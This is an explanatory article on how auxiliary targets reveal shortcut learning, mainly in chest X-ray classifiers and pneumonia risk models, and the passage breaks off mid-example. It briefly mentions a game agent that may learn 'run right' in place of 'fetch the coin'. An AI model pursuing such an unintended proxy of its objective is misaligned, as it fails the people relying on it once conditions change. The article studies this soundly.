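# What extra prediction targets reveal about models trained on a single objective

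## What a single score leaves undetermined

Developers train most machine-learning models on one main target, which is either an outcome to predict or a score to maximise. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its performance on that target stops improving. An auxiliary target is any other outcome that the developer, or someone who examines the model later, predicts, trains on or measures. Engineers often add auxiliary targets simply because they can make a model more accurate, but they can also help to find out how a model arrives at its predictions. This matters because a model can do well on its main target in a way nobody intended. Work on this diagnostic use is scattered across medical prediction, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the training of language models. Some of its reasoning comes from epidemiology, where researchers have long had to tell real effects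 from misleading correlations.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a flexible tube that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) cite a dataset in which more than 70% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. A program that looks for drains will therefore find many collapsed lungs, but it will be of little use because a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis.

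In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues found that a pneumothorax classifier relied on chest drains. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with drains and 0.77 on cases without.

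Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with other data. They trained a standard image network on up to 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,314 images, and tested it on CheXpert and on NIH-CXR14, a collection of 112,120 images from a different source. Each test used 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor drain, and only the share of pneumothorax images that showed a drain changed between tests.

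| Positive images in the test | AUC, CheXpert | AUC, NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

A pure drain detector would score 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 on these tests, so the network had clearly learned something about lungs as well. But its score fell by 4 points on CheXpert and 9 on NIH-CXR14 when the drains were excluded, and going from 4,000 to 24,000 training images narrowed the gap between the top and bottom rows only slightly. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer models trained on images paired with text, and five of them still did better on pneumothorax with drains than without.

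Such gaps could arise because doctors tend to drain larger collapses, which are easier to see, but this cannot explain the results in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026). In its CheXpert training data, three quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and three quarters of the other cases had none. The network's AUC was 0.995 on test cases that fitted this pattern, but 0.23 on the exceptions, which were collapsed lungs without drains and drains without collapsed lungs. If undrained collapses were merely hard to see, the AUC would fall towards 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the network usually ranked drains without disease above disease without drains. The test set had only 100 images, but the result held over ten training runs.

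### Some terms

The main target here is the label "pneumothorax". Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. For a yes-or-no label, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over the images.

The drain is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the main target in the training data but fails when circumstances change. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) expresses this in probabilities, with y as the label and s as the cue. The distribution of s depends on the label in the training data, P(s | y), but not in the test data, P(s). The way labels and cues together produce images stays the same.

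A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without one causing the other. Researchers use the words shortcut, spurious correlation and confounder almost interchangeably, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) proposes a common taxonomy to sort them out. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes shortcut learning in general as the capture of correlations that confounders induce. The drain does not quite fit that description, because the disease itself leads to the drain. A better example comes from *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* by Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), which used a Spanish X-ray collection called PadChest. In the paper's training data, 219 of about 34,400 images from one manufacturer's machines had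 the pneumothorax label, against 29 of about 34,700 from another's. X-ray machines don't cause collapsed lungs, so presumably something else, such as the ward a patient came from, affected both the choice of machine and the risk of disease. That other factor would be the confounder, and any trace that the machine leaves on the image is a possible shortcut.

Finally, a model could match its labels perfectly and still be wrong about patients, because the label is a proxy label, a measured outcome used for training in place of the thing one cares about. CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, for example, use diagnoses that software extracted from written radiology reports, rather than diagnoses a doctor made by examining each image. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) compared the NIH-CXR14 labels with three sets of labels that experts had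 made by looking at the images. Agreement was moderate at best, and for pneumonia it was slight or absent.

### Many models, one score

Graf and colleagues compared several pneumothorax classifiers on one test set. An earlier model from another group had an AUC of 0.940, and one of their own had 0.941. On the images without tubes, the earlier model fell to 0.890 while theirs stayed at 0.941. The overall AUCs did not reveal this difference, though its exact size is uncertain because only 39 of the positive images lacked a tube.

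Those two models came from different training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that models can behave differently even when their training differs only in the random numbers used. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with about equally good performance on held-out data (data from the same source, kept out of training). If R(f) is the average loss of a predictor f on such data, many different f may have an R(f) close to the lowest possible value, and a pipeline that responds only to R(f) will return an arbitrary one of them.

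D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%. More early case counts would barely help to distinguish the two pairs. Measuring something else, such as how long patients stay infectious, would distinguish them, and D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists do use outside data of this sort to constrain their models.

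The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy was 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated versions the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from pictures of the retina. The copies differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

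Murali and colleagues tested which of two rules a network had learned. They stacked two small pictures, either of which was enough to predict the label, and treated the lower one, a coat or a dress, as the one the network should use. When the upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, the network reached 99.95% accuracy on held-out data, but accuracy fell to about 51%, roughly chance, when the researchers blanked out the digit. When the upper picture was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to learn than the clothes, accuracy was 99.12% and stayed at 98.95% after they blanked out the photograph. The near-perfect scores on the original pictures didn't reveal that the two networks relied on different rules, and the network that used the digit scored slightly higher. The same ambiguity arises when a game-playing agent is trained only on levels with a coin at the right-hand edge,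 since "fetch the coin" and "run right" earn the same reward.

The drain is a harder problem than this. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the shortcut carries information about the label that the intended cue lacks. Their example is the ink that doctors draw around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. The ink records a judgement that may have rested on facts outside the picture, so the best-scoring model has to use it. A drain records a doctor's decision in much the same way. When a problem is underspecified, the competing rules score equally well, and a second measurement can be used to choose between them without lowering the score. In a structural failure, the shortcut raises the score, so a model that gives it up does worse. Kina and Petersen's figures give an idea of how much worse. When they recalibrated their network's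 outputs separately for images with and without drains, the AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on the exceptions and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on the pattern-fitting cases. The network had learned signs of the disease, but the drain had outweighed them in its original outputs.

### Three ways of adding a target

With labels for which X-rays show a drain, a researcher can train a model jointly, build a separate model, or probe a finished one. Researchers can use these methods to answer different questions.

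In joint training the network gets a second output. An image network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and a last layer or layers, called a head, turn that state into a particular prediction. With one head for pneumothorax and another for drains, both read from the same internal state, which is then a shared representation. Training lowers the joint loss

L = L_main + Σ w_k L_k

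where L_main is the loss on the main target, L_k is the loss on the k-th auxiliary target, and the weight w_k sets how much that target counts. With every w_k at zero this is ordinary training. With positive weights, each training step moves the shared layers in a direction that serves all the heads at once. Cheplygina and colleagues propose exactly this use of drain labels, and their preliminary experiments tended to show better performance, though they held the results back for further validation. Comparing the main score with and without the extra head shows whether the auxiliary target helped. It does not show whether the pneumothorax head relies on drains. The experiment has also changed its own subject, because the representation now contains information about drains that the training put there on purpose.

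An extra loss term can also discourage a model's score from depending on a feature. Kina and Petersen tried a penalty that grows with the difference in average pneumothorax score between images with and without drains, computed separately for patients who have the disease and patients who don't. The total is still a main loss plus a weighted term, but the drain label now constrains the pneumothorax score instead of being predicted by a separate head.

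A separate model can be trained to detect chest drains without changing the original pneumothorax model. Cheplygina and colleagues trained one on labels from two annotators without medical training. It reached an AUC of about 0.92 on images labelled by the same annotators and about 0.90 on a held-out set with expert labels. Graf and colleagues' detector for standard chest tubes reached 0.977. These results show that drains are easy to detect in the images, so a pneumothorax model could use them as a shortcut. But the two models share no parameters, so the detector's accuracy can't establish whether the pneumothorax model does this. The detector is useful for sorting images. Graf and colleagues ran theirs over 20,000 X-ray studies to set aside patients with tubes, then looked for collapsed lungs not mentioned in the written report. The system flagged 62 studies, and a radiologist confirmed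 nine of them. Errors in the detector carry over into the sorting, however. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images by eye in a set where a model had supplied the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and in three of them a drain was visible despite the label "no drain".

A probe is a small predictor trained on the frozen internal state of a finished model. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes at different depths of MedCLIP, a medical image-and-text model, and trained them on the sum of their losses. Although this sum resembles a joint loss, each probe learned only from its own term, because MedCLIP was frozen and the probes shared no weights. The probes predicted disease, and the researchers compared the results with and without drains (AUC 0.840 and 0.812 at the last probe). Other probes predict the suspect attribute itself. Sourget and colleagues used probes to predict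 patients' sex from the internal state of one chest X-ray model, with an AUC of 0.98. If a probe can predict an attribute, the model encodes information about it. The model uses that information only if its output depends on it, and Sourget and colleagues warn that their probes do not establish this.

### How seldom anyone checks

Few studies make any of these comparisons. For *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024, analysed 37 in detail, and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.)

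A closely related practice, reporting results by patient group, is uncommon for commercial radiology AI. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 validation studies of radiology products already on sale. Only 77 reported both the breakdown of patients by sex, age or ethnicity and the product's performance in those groups, and the share did not rise detectably over the years. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, found no performance results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of them.

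Walston and colleagues also calculate how low a model's sensitivity can be within a group, given its overall sensitivity. If the model detects a share S of all cases and the group makes up a share x of those cases, the minimum is 1 − (1 − S)/x, which occurs when every missed case falls in that group. One product averaged 84% overall, and women were 47% of patients, so its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. The same calculation is more alarming for pneumothorax cases without a chest tube, because these untreated cases are the ones a hospital most needs to find. They made up a fifth of the pneumothorax cases in Graf and colleagues' test set, where an overall sensitivity of 84% would be compatible with finding only 20% of them.

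The drain was discovered because a radiologist suspected it and because enough X-rays show the drain without the disease or the disease without the drain. Neither condition holds in general. Someone has to choose the second outcome, often without knowing what the shortcut is, and a badly chosen one may track the main target whichever rule the model has learned. When does a second outcome reveal which rule that is?

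## When a second target can separate two explanations

Suppose a model could have learned either of two rules. A second outcome can reveal which rule it learned if three premises hold:

1. The two rules fit the main target equally well, so the main score cannot distinguish them.
2. The rules imply different relations between the model's output and a second variable that someone has measured.
3. The investigator knows how that variable relates to the main target, and therefore which relation a sound model would show.

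An invented example with round numbers satisfies all three. Real cases can violate any of them.

### Two hospitals

Hospitals A and B each contribute 500 X-rays, one per patient. At A, 400 patients have a lung disease, and at B, 100 do. The hospital rule flags every patient from A, perhaps because A's machines leave a mark on the image. The lesion rule flags images with a visible lesion. At both hospitals, it has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of diseased patients) and a specificity of 80% (it passes 80% of healthy ones).

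| | Hospital rule | Lesion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all patients flagged, A and B | 100% and 0% | 68% and 32% |
| Share of diseased patients flagged, A and B | 100% and 0% | 80% and 80% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged, A and B | 100% and 0% | 20% and 20% |
| Correct if the disease rates swap | 20% | 80% |

Each rule misses 100 diseased patients and wrongly flags 100 healthy ones, so both are right about 800 of the 1,000 patients. No statistic based only on flags and diagnoses can distinguish them.

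Comparing patients with the same diagnosis can distinguish the hospital rule from the lesion rule. Among the diseased, the hospital rule flags everyone at A and nobody at B, while the lesion rule flags 80% at both. An overall correlation between flags and hospital can't distinguish them, because the lesion rule also flags more patients at A (340, versus 160 at B), where there is more disease. A perfect test would have an even larger gap, flagging 400 and 100. The same-diagnosis comparison needs only the existing data, yet it predicts what will happen if the disease rates swap. The hospital rule will then be right about only 200 patients.

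Fairness research uses the same comparison to look for discrimination. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define equalized odds as a predictor's output being independent of a person's group, given the true outcome. They contrast this with demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions in every group. Demographic parity would rule out even a perfect predictor if outcome rates differ between groups, as they do between the hospitals here.

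### When the rules do not tie

The first premise is fragile because the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probabilities a model assigns and not only on its yes-or-no flags. A model that combines the two cues has a lower cross-entropy than either rule. At A, 94% of patients with a visible lesion have the disease, as do 50% of those without one. At B the figures are 50% and 6%. A model that outputs these four probabilities has a cross-entropy of about 0.37 and an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 and 0.80 for a model that uses one cue and outputs 80% or 20%. Ordinary training would therefore tend towards the model that combines both cues.

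*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified linear model with unlimited data. If the cues are independent given the label, logistic regression weights each by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the cue agrees with the label. The lesion and the hospital both agree with the diagnosis 80% of the time, so they get equal weight.

The argument does not need an exact tie. The mixed model gives diseased patients an average probability of 85% at A and 41% at B, so comparing diseased patients across the two hospitals still shows that the model relies on the hospital. But, as with the chest drain, removing that reliance now reduces accuracy on data like the training data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) measured this loss for text classifiers, using three datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut. It compared ordinary training with invariant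 risk minimisation, a method for finding a predictor that works best in several training environments at once. The invariant models lost 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points of accuracy on data like the training data, and gained 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed. Training also favours some cues over others. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut is easier to learn when it correlates more strongly with the true label.

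### When a bad rule passes

Different rules can also have the same relation to the second variable. For example, a model might detect lesions at hospital A but chest drains at hospital B, where 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones have a drain. It flags 80% of diseased patients at both hospitals, so it passes the comparison, but it will fail as soon as B changes its policy on drains.

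Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, explain why this gap is hard to close. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a variable if changing only that variable would never change the prediction. Checking this directly would require X-raying the same patient, in the same condition, at both hospitals. Instead, they derive statistical independences that every invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. A predictor can satisfy these without being invariant, partly because they describe groups, and effects on individuals can cancel out. For example, a hospital's mark might raise the scores of some diseased patients and lower those of others, leaving the distribution of scores unchanged.

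A failed comparison is therefore more informative than a passed one. The comparison also needs all the relevant kinds of patient. If everyone at A had the disease and nobody at B did, the comparison would be impossible however many patients the hospitals added. The wrong rule would even get the better main score, because the hospital rule would be right every time and the lesion rule only 80% of the time.

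### When a good rule fails

The most serious objection is to the third premise. Suppose A is a referral centre that sees more advanced disease. Three quarters of its diseased patients have large lesions, compared with one quarter at B, and a model detects 90% of large lesions and 60% of small ones. It will flag 82.5% of diseased patients at A and 67.5% at B. The model fails the comparison even though it does not use the hospital.

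Hardt and colleagues prove that statistics alone cannot resolve such cases. They describe two scenarios, which one can picture as lending. In one, the score combines evidence about the applicant's finances with a bonus for belonging to a certain group. In the other, the score is the applicant's wealth, which fully determines the chance of repayment but differs between the groups. Only the first score looks like profiling. But the researchers choose the numbers so that score, repayment and group have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Both scores therefore violate equalized odds to the same degree, and no test based on these three variables can tell them apart. Seeing the input features doesn't help either, unless someone knows what the features mean or makes assumptions about what causes what.

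The third premise must therefore come from knowledge of how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues show that the choice of comparison also depends on this knowledge. In one of their examples, a model predicts a film review's star rating from its text, and the film's genre should not affect the prediction. They treat the rating as a cause of the text, so an invariant model's output must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. In another example, a model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and the review's sentiment should not affect the prediction. Here the text causes the votes. If a hidden common cause links sentiment to votes, the output must be independent of sentiment across all reviews, rather than among reviews with the same votes. The two conditions are generally incompatible. X-ray diagnosis resembles the film example because the disease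 shapes the image, so the hospital comparison looks at diseased and healthy patients separately.

Veitch and colleagues trained language models on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the text to see how much the predictions changed. When the model predicted whether a product was clothing, which is a cause of the text, the penalty that matched this causal direction made predictions more stable than no penalty did, while the other penalty made them less stable.

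### Building the comparison into training

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) turned this reasoning into a training method in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. They begin with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, in which the main label Y and an auxiliary label V both have arrows to the image X. No arrow joins Y and V, but an unobserved third factor makes them correlate. In the hospital example, Y is the disease, V is the hospital, and the third factor is whatever brings more diseased patients to hospital A. The disease affects the image only through a part of it called X*, here the lesion. Makar and colleagues assume that the correlation between Y and V may change after training, but that diseases and hospitals will still affect images in the same way.

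In a population where Y and V are independent, the graph implies that the best predictor depends only on X*, since the hospital no longer adds information about the disease. X* is independent of V in this population, so the predictor's output is too. The predictor's average loss also stays the same however the correlation between disease and hospital changes. A model that is optimal in this idealised population is therefore a safe choice for all the others.

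Real training data come from a different population, but weights can imitate the ideal one. Each example gets the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

In the hospital data, a diseased patient from A gets a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, and a diseased patient from B gets 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. The 400 diseased patients from A then have a total weight of 250, as do the 100 from B. The weights balance the healthy patients in the same way. On the weighted data, the lesion rule still scores 80%, but the hospital rule drops to 50%.

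Training then minimises

Σ u_i ℓ(h(φ(x_i)), y_i) + α · MMD²(φ₀, φ₁)

φ(x) is the network's internal state, h is the head, ℓ is the loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It takes the average value of each function in a chosen class under both distributions and finds the largest difference. Here it compares the weighted internal states for the two values of V, and it is zero only if their distributions match. The network needs V only during training.

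The weights and the penalty compensate for each other's weaknesses. With weights alone, a few heavily weighted patients have a large influence, so the result depends too much on who is in the sample. A penalty without weights pushes the network towards equal predictions for both hospitals, even though they have different rates of disease. Applying the penalty separately to diseased and healthy patients is also correct under this graph, but networks train on small batches. If 10% of patients are diseased, a batch of 16 contains only about two of them.

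Makar and colleagues first tested the method on pictures of gulls and warblers pasted onto water or land, with the background matching the bird in 90% of training images. It did better than the alternatives, especially when the test backgrounds differed most from those in training. It even helped when background and bird were uncorrelated in training, presumably because a network that can't use the background has less to learn from a limited sample. This last advantage disappeared with noisier backgrounds.

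In their second test, the model predicted pneumonia from CheXpert X-rays, and the patient's sex was the shortcut. They removed women without pneumonia until 90% of the women and 10% of the men had the disease. In the shifted test set, half of each sex had it.

| Training method | AUC, shifted test | AUC, same pattern as training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
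| Penalty only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Penalty within each diagnosis | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The 13-point gain over ordinary training probably overstates how much the shortcut matters. The ordinary network was also 14 points worse on the unshifted test, where relying on sex should have helped it, and its results varied widely over the five runs. The comparison with weights alone is cleaner because the methods with and without the penalty were about equal on the unshifted test. Adding the penalty gained 6 points after the shift.

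The main limitation, which Makar and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone must suspect the shortcut in advance and have a label for it. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) tries to avoid this requirement by assuming that the parts of a model's representation that correlate most strongly with the label encode shortcuts. In the two-hospital data, the lesion and the hospital correlate equally well with the disease, so this assumption would not help. Alavi notes that the problem is general, because two causal models can produce identical training data and still differ in which cue is stable.

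Training a model to ignore one known shortcut can also harm some patients if it still relies on other shortcuts. Suppose a linear model gives the lesion a weight of 1, the hospital 1.5 and a chest drain 1. For a diseased patient at B who has a drain, the lesion and the drain together outweigh the hospital, and the model correctly predicts disease. If training removes the drain's influence, the hospital outweighs the lesion and the model misses the disease. Alavi shows that in his simplified model, accuracy for the worst-off group never falls as training neutralises more shortcuts, but accuracy for other groups can fall. When he fitted such models to simulated data, 98.4% of the predicted losses in accuracy occurred.

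### Two targets with a hidden common cause

Makar and colleagues use the auxiliary label to limit what the network can rely on. Adding a second head that predicts this label does almost the opposite. *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (Makino, Geras and Cho, 2022) starts from the same causal graph but treats both labels as targets, y and y′. Its example is indoor photographs of people, with hats and scarves as the targets. The season, u, affects the picture only through what people wear.

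The joint distribution of picture and clothes is

p(x, y, y′) = p(x | y, y′) p(y, y′), with p(y, y′) = ∫ p(y | u) p(y′ | u) p(u) du

The season appears only in p(y, y′). Once the clothes are fixed, it makes no further difference to the picture, so p(x | y, y′) stays the same when the mix of seasons changes. A classifier estimates the reverse, the probability of the clothes given the picture. By Bayes' rule this is

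p(y, y′ | x) = p(x | y, y′) p(y, y′) / p(x)

This expression contains p(y, y′), so it changes with the seasons even though hats and scarves look the same all year.

For example, suppose that 40% of people in the training photographs wear both a hat and a scarf, 40% wear neither, and 10% wear each one alone. A new photograph clearly shows a scarf, but the top of the head is so blurred that that part of the picture fits a hat and a bare head equally well. The scarf is then the only evidence about the hat, and the correct probability of a hat is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. In a season when people choose hats and scarves independently and half of them wear hats, the correct probability would be 50%.

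Makino and colleagues correct for this after training. Their method picks the pair of labels that maximises

log p(y | x) + log p(y′ | x) − α log p(y, y′)

where p(y, y′) comes from counting label pairs in the training data. With α = 0 this is ordinary prediction, and with α = 1 it removes the influence of the training frequencies. In the example, the hat now gets 0.8/0.4 = 2 and the bare head 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the scarf no longer favours either. The formula treats the two predictions as independent given the picture, which contradicts the causal graph. Makino and colleagues accept this for convenience, because it lets them use existing networks without retraining.

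Makino and colleagues tested the correction on 8,035 photographs of people, using label pairs such as long hair and hats, and on a much larger collection of indoor scenes. To simulate a change of season, they reweighted the test images so that different label pairs became common. The best α and the gain in accuracy both increased with the size of the change. The correlation between the best α and a measure of how similar the label frequencies remained was −0.847. For predicting long hair with hats as the second target, the correction improved accuracy by roughly 20% under the most severe change, with a small loss on ordinary data. In one anomalous case, predicting long sleeves with hats as the second target, accuracy rose as the supposed severity increased. They blame their measure of severity for this result.

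The main experiments use the best α for each test, which nobody would know in advance. Also, reweighting test images keeps p(x | y, y′) fixed by construction, so the experiments show that the correction works if this quantity is stable, but not that it is stable in real life.

The gains were similar when Makino and colleagues trained a separate network for each target. The confounding therefore does not require a shared representation, since a network trained only on hats can also learn to respond to scarves. But joint training can make a model rely more on irrelevant features, as Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*. They built artificial datasets in which each label had its own cause and the correlation between the labels changed after training. On a dataset of handwritten digits placed side by side in pairs,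 joint training raised accuracy on the training data from 98.1% to 98.7% compared with training on one task at a time, but lowered it on the changed data from 87.4% to 84.6%. The irrelevant digit's share of the predictions' sensitivity to the input also rose from 26% to 33%, so adding a second head can increase the reliance that an investigator hopes to detect with it.

### Four kinds of auxiliary target

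What a second target can reveal depends on its place in the causal graph. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, the main possibilities are these:

| Auxiliary target | Example | What to expect of a sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Another measure of the same goal | A radiologist's own reading of the image | It predicts this measure about as well as the original label |
| An outcome that should be unpredictable | A later cataract operation | Its score has no association with the outcome among patients with the same diagnosis |
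| A suspected shortcut | The hospital or the X-ray machine | Its score has no association with the shortcut among patients with the same diagnosis |
| An intermediate event | Insertion of a chest drain | It detects the disease before the event as well as after |

If a model does well on labels from written reports but badly on a radiologist's reading of the images, it may have learned something peculiar to the reports, but the discrepancy alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. Good results on both are reassuring only to the extent that the two measures have different sources of error. Two labels extracted from the same report, for example, would share most of their mistakes.

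Epidemiologists call an outcome that should be unpredictable a negative control outcome, and predicting it successfully is a warning sign. A collapsed lung does not cause cataracts, so a link between the model's score and later cataract operations would suggest that the model responds to something else, such as age. Finding no link is informative about a confounder only if that confounder would have produced one.

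The two-hospital comparison applies directly to a suspected shortcut, provided that disease severity does not also differ between the groups. The comparison is based on the model's diagnosis, not on how well a second head or a probe can identify the hospital. However, one method, shortcut testing, uses joint training to vary how strongly a network encodes an attribute such as the hospital, then checks whether the network's errors change.

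Intermediate events are the hardest to interpret. The disease leads to the drain, so the graph used by Makar and colleagues, which has no arrow between the two labels, does not apply. Doctors tend to drain larger collapses, so even a model that ignores drains would probably give drained patients higher scores. A fairer test would use X-rays taken before any drain went in, or compare patients whose collapses are of similar size. Treatment causes another problem when the main target is a later outcome such as death. If the treatment works, a model may learn to assign a low risk to the patients doctors treated most urgently. Predicting treatment alongside death could reveal this pattern, because many of the low-risk patients would have a high predicted probability of treatment. It would not show how many of them would have died without treatment.

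## Extra outputs that improve a prediction without explaining it

In pneumonia research in the 1990s, effective treatment made some high-risk patients look safe. The most accurate models had extra outputs that improved their predictions of death, but a different kind of model exposed the problem.

### Predicting death from pneumonia

Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell (1995), in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, tried to identify pneumonia patients at low enough risk to be treated at home. They used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. Most records contained 30 measurements taken before admission, such as age, sex and pulse, and 35 laboratory results that usually come later, such as blood counts. The laboratory results couldn't be inputs because they don't exist yet when the doctor has to decide, so the researchers used them as extra outputs.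 Their network took in the 30 early measurements and learned to predict both the patient's risk and the laboratory results from one shared layer.

To measure error, they had the model pick out the safest tenth of patients, the safest fifth and so on up to the safest half, and calculated what share of each group died. They trained each network on only 1,000 patients, using another 1,000 to decide when to stop training and about 12,000 to test it. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

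They also changed how the network learned the main target. The records show only whether a patient lived or died, so ordinary training pulls the predictions for two nearly identical patients towards opposite values if only one of them died. Their alternative, called rankprop, trains the network to rank patients by risk. Before each round of training, it sorts all the survivors below all the patients who died, and orders the patients within each group by the network's current predictions. The network then learns to predict each patient's position in this list.

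The headline comparison combines both changes. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, also gives results for rankprop alone, which makes it possible to separate them:

| Patients ranked safest | Ordinary training | Rankprop | Rankprop and extra outputs | Share of the gain due to extra outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0140 | 0.0083 | 0.0074 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.0190 | 0.0144 | 0.0127 | 27% |
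| 30% | 0.0252 | 0.0210 | 0.0197 | 24% |
| 40% | 0.0340 | 0.0289 | 0.0269 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.0421 | 0.0386 | 0.0364 | 39% |

Most of the improvement came from the ranking method. The extra outputs reduced the remaining errors by 6 to 12%, and the reduction was statistically significant only for the three larger groups. With the extra outputs, the tenth of test patients ranked safest (about 1,200 people) included an average of about nine deaths instead of ten.

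### Where the gain comes from

Extra outputs could help for reasons unrelated to their content. They might add noise, which sometimes stops a network from fitting its training data too closely, or use up some of the network's capacity. Caruana tested this by shuffling the extra targets among the patients, so that each patient got somebody else's laboratory results, and the benefit disappeared. He also tried many network sizes to rule out capacity. The gain therefore depends on the connection between a patient's laboratory results and that patient's risk.

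Caruana's main explanation is that related targets give the network more evidence about the same underlying feature. Suppose poor kidney function raises the risk of death and also changes several blood values. Only about 110 of 1,000 training patients die, and some of them die for other reasons, so deaths alone are a weak guide to which early measurements indicate kidney trouble. The blood values vary from patient to patient and have different sources of error, so a network that also has to predict them can learn the kidney feature more reliably. The risk output can then use that feature. When Caruana applied the same idea to a method that makes predictions from similar past patients, extra targets helped about as much as roughly 50% more training data would have.

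An extra output can also make a network use information it would otherwise ignore. In a simulated driving task, Caruana found that networks trained only to steer often ignored lane markings, which are small and not always present. When he added eight extra targets, including the position of the centre line, the steering error was 16% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone. This suggests that the original networks had not used some useful information. Because he added all eight targets together, the result doesn't show what that information was, or what the original networks had used to steer.

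In the pneumonia work, Caruana added a second prediction of death, trained in the ordinary way, to the network that already had rankprop and the laboratory results. This extra output contained no new information about the patients, yet the error in the safest tenth fell from 0.0074 to 0.0066. The error in the safest half rose slightly, from 0.0364 to 0.0371. Ordinary training works best where almost everyone survives, which is where rankprop has the most trouble. A better main score therefore does not show that the extra target measures something new.

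Caruana looked inside one network to see whether it had learned which targets were related. He trained it on 120 artificial functions of the form "if A is above ½, then B, otherwise C", each using three of six variables, and measured how strongly each output depended on each unit in the shared layer. Outputs shared more units when their functions had more variables in common. This kind of analysis can show that two predictions have a common basis. It might show, for example, that predicted pneumonia risk and blood counts depend on the same units, but someone would still have to find out what those units respond to.

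Caruana writes that the paper addresses only accuracy, not whether anyone can understand what a network has learned. He expects users to ignore the extra predictions once training is over.

### An uncorrelated target that helps

The pneumonia researchers could also train one network to predict the laboratory results and feed its predictions into a second network as inputs. This worked less well than using the results as outputs. *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* (Caruana and de Sa, 1996) explains why with an artificial problem.

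The main target is σ(A + B), where A and B are random numbers between −5 and 5, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network receives A and B as ten-digit binary codes, which it has to learn to decode from only 50 examples. The extra variable is σ(A − B).

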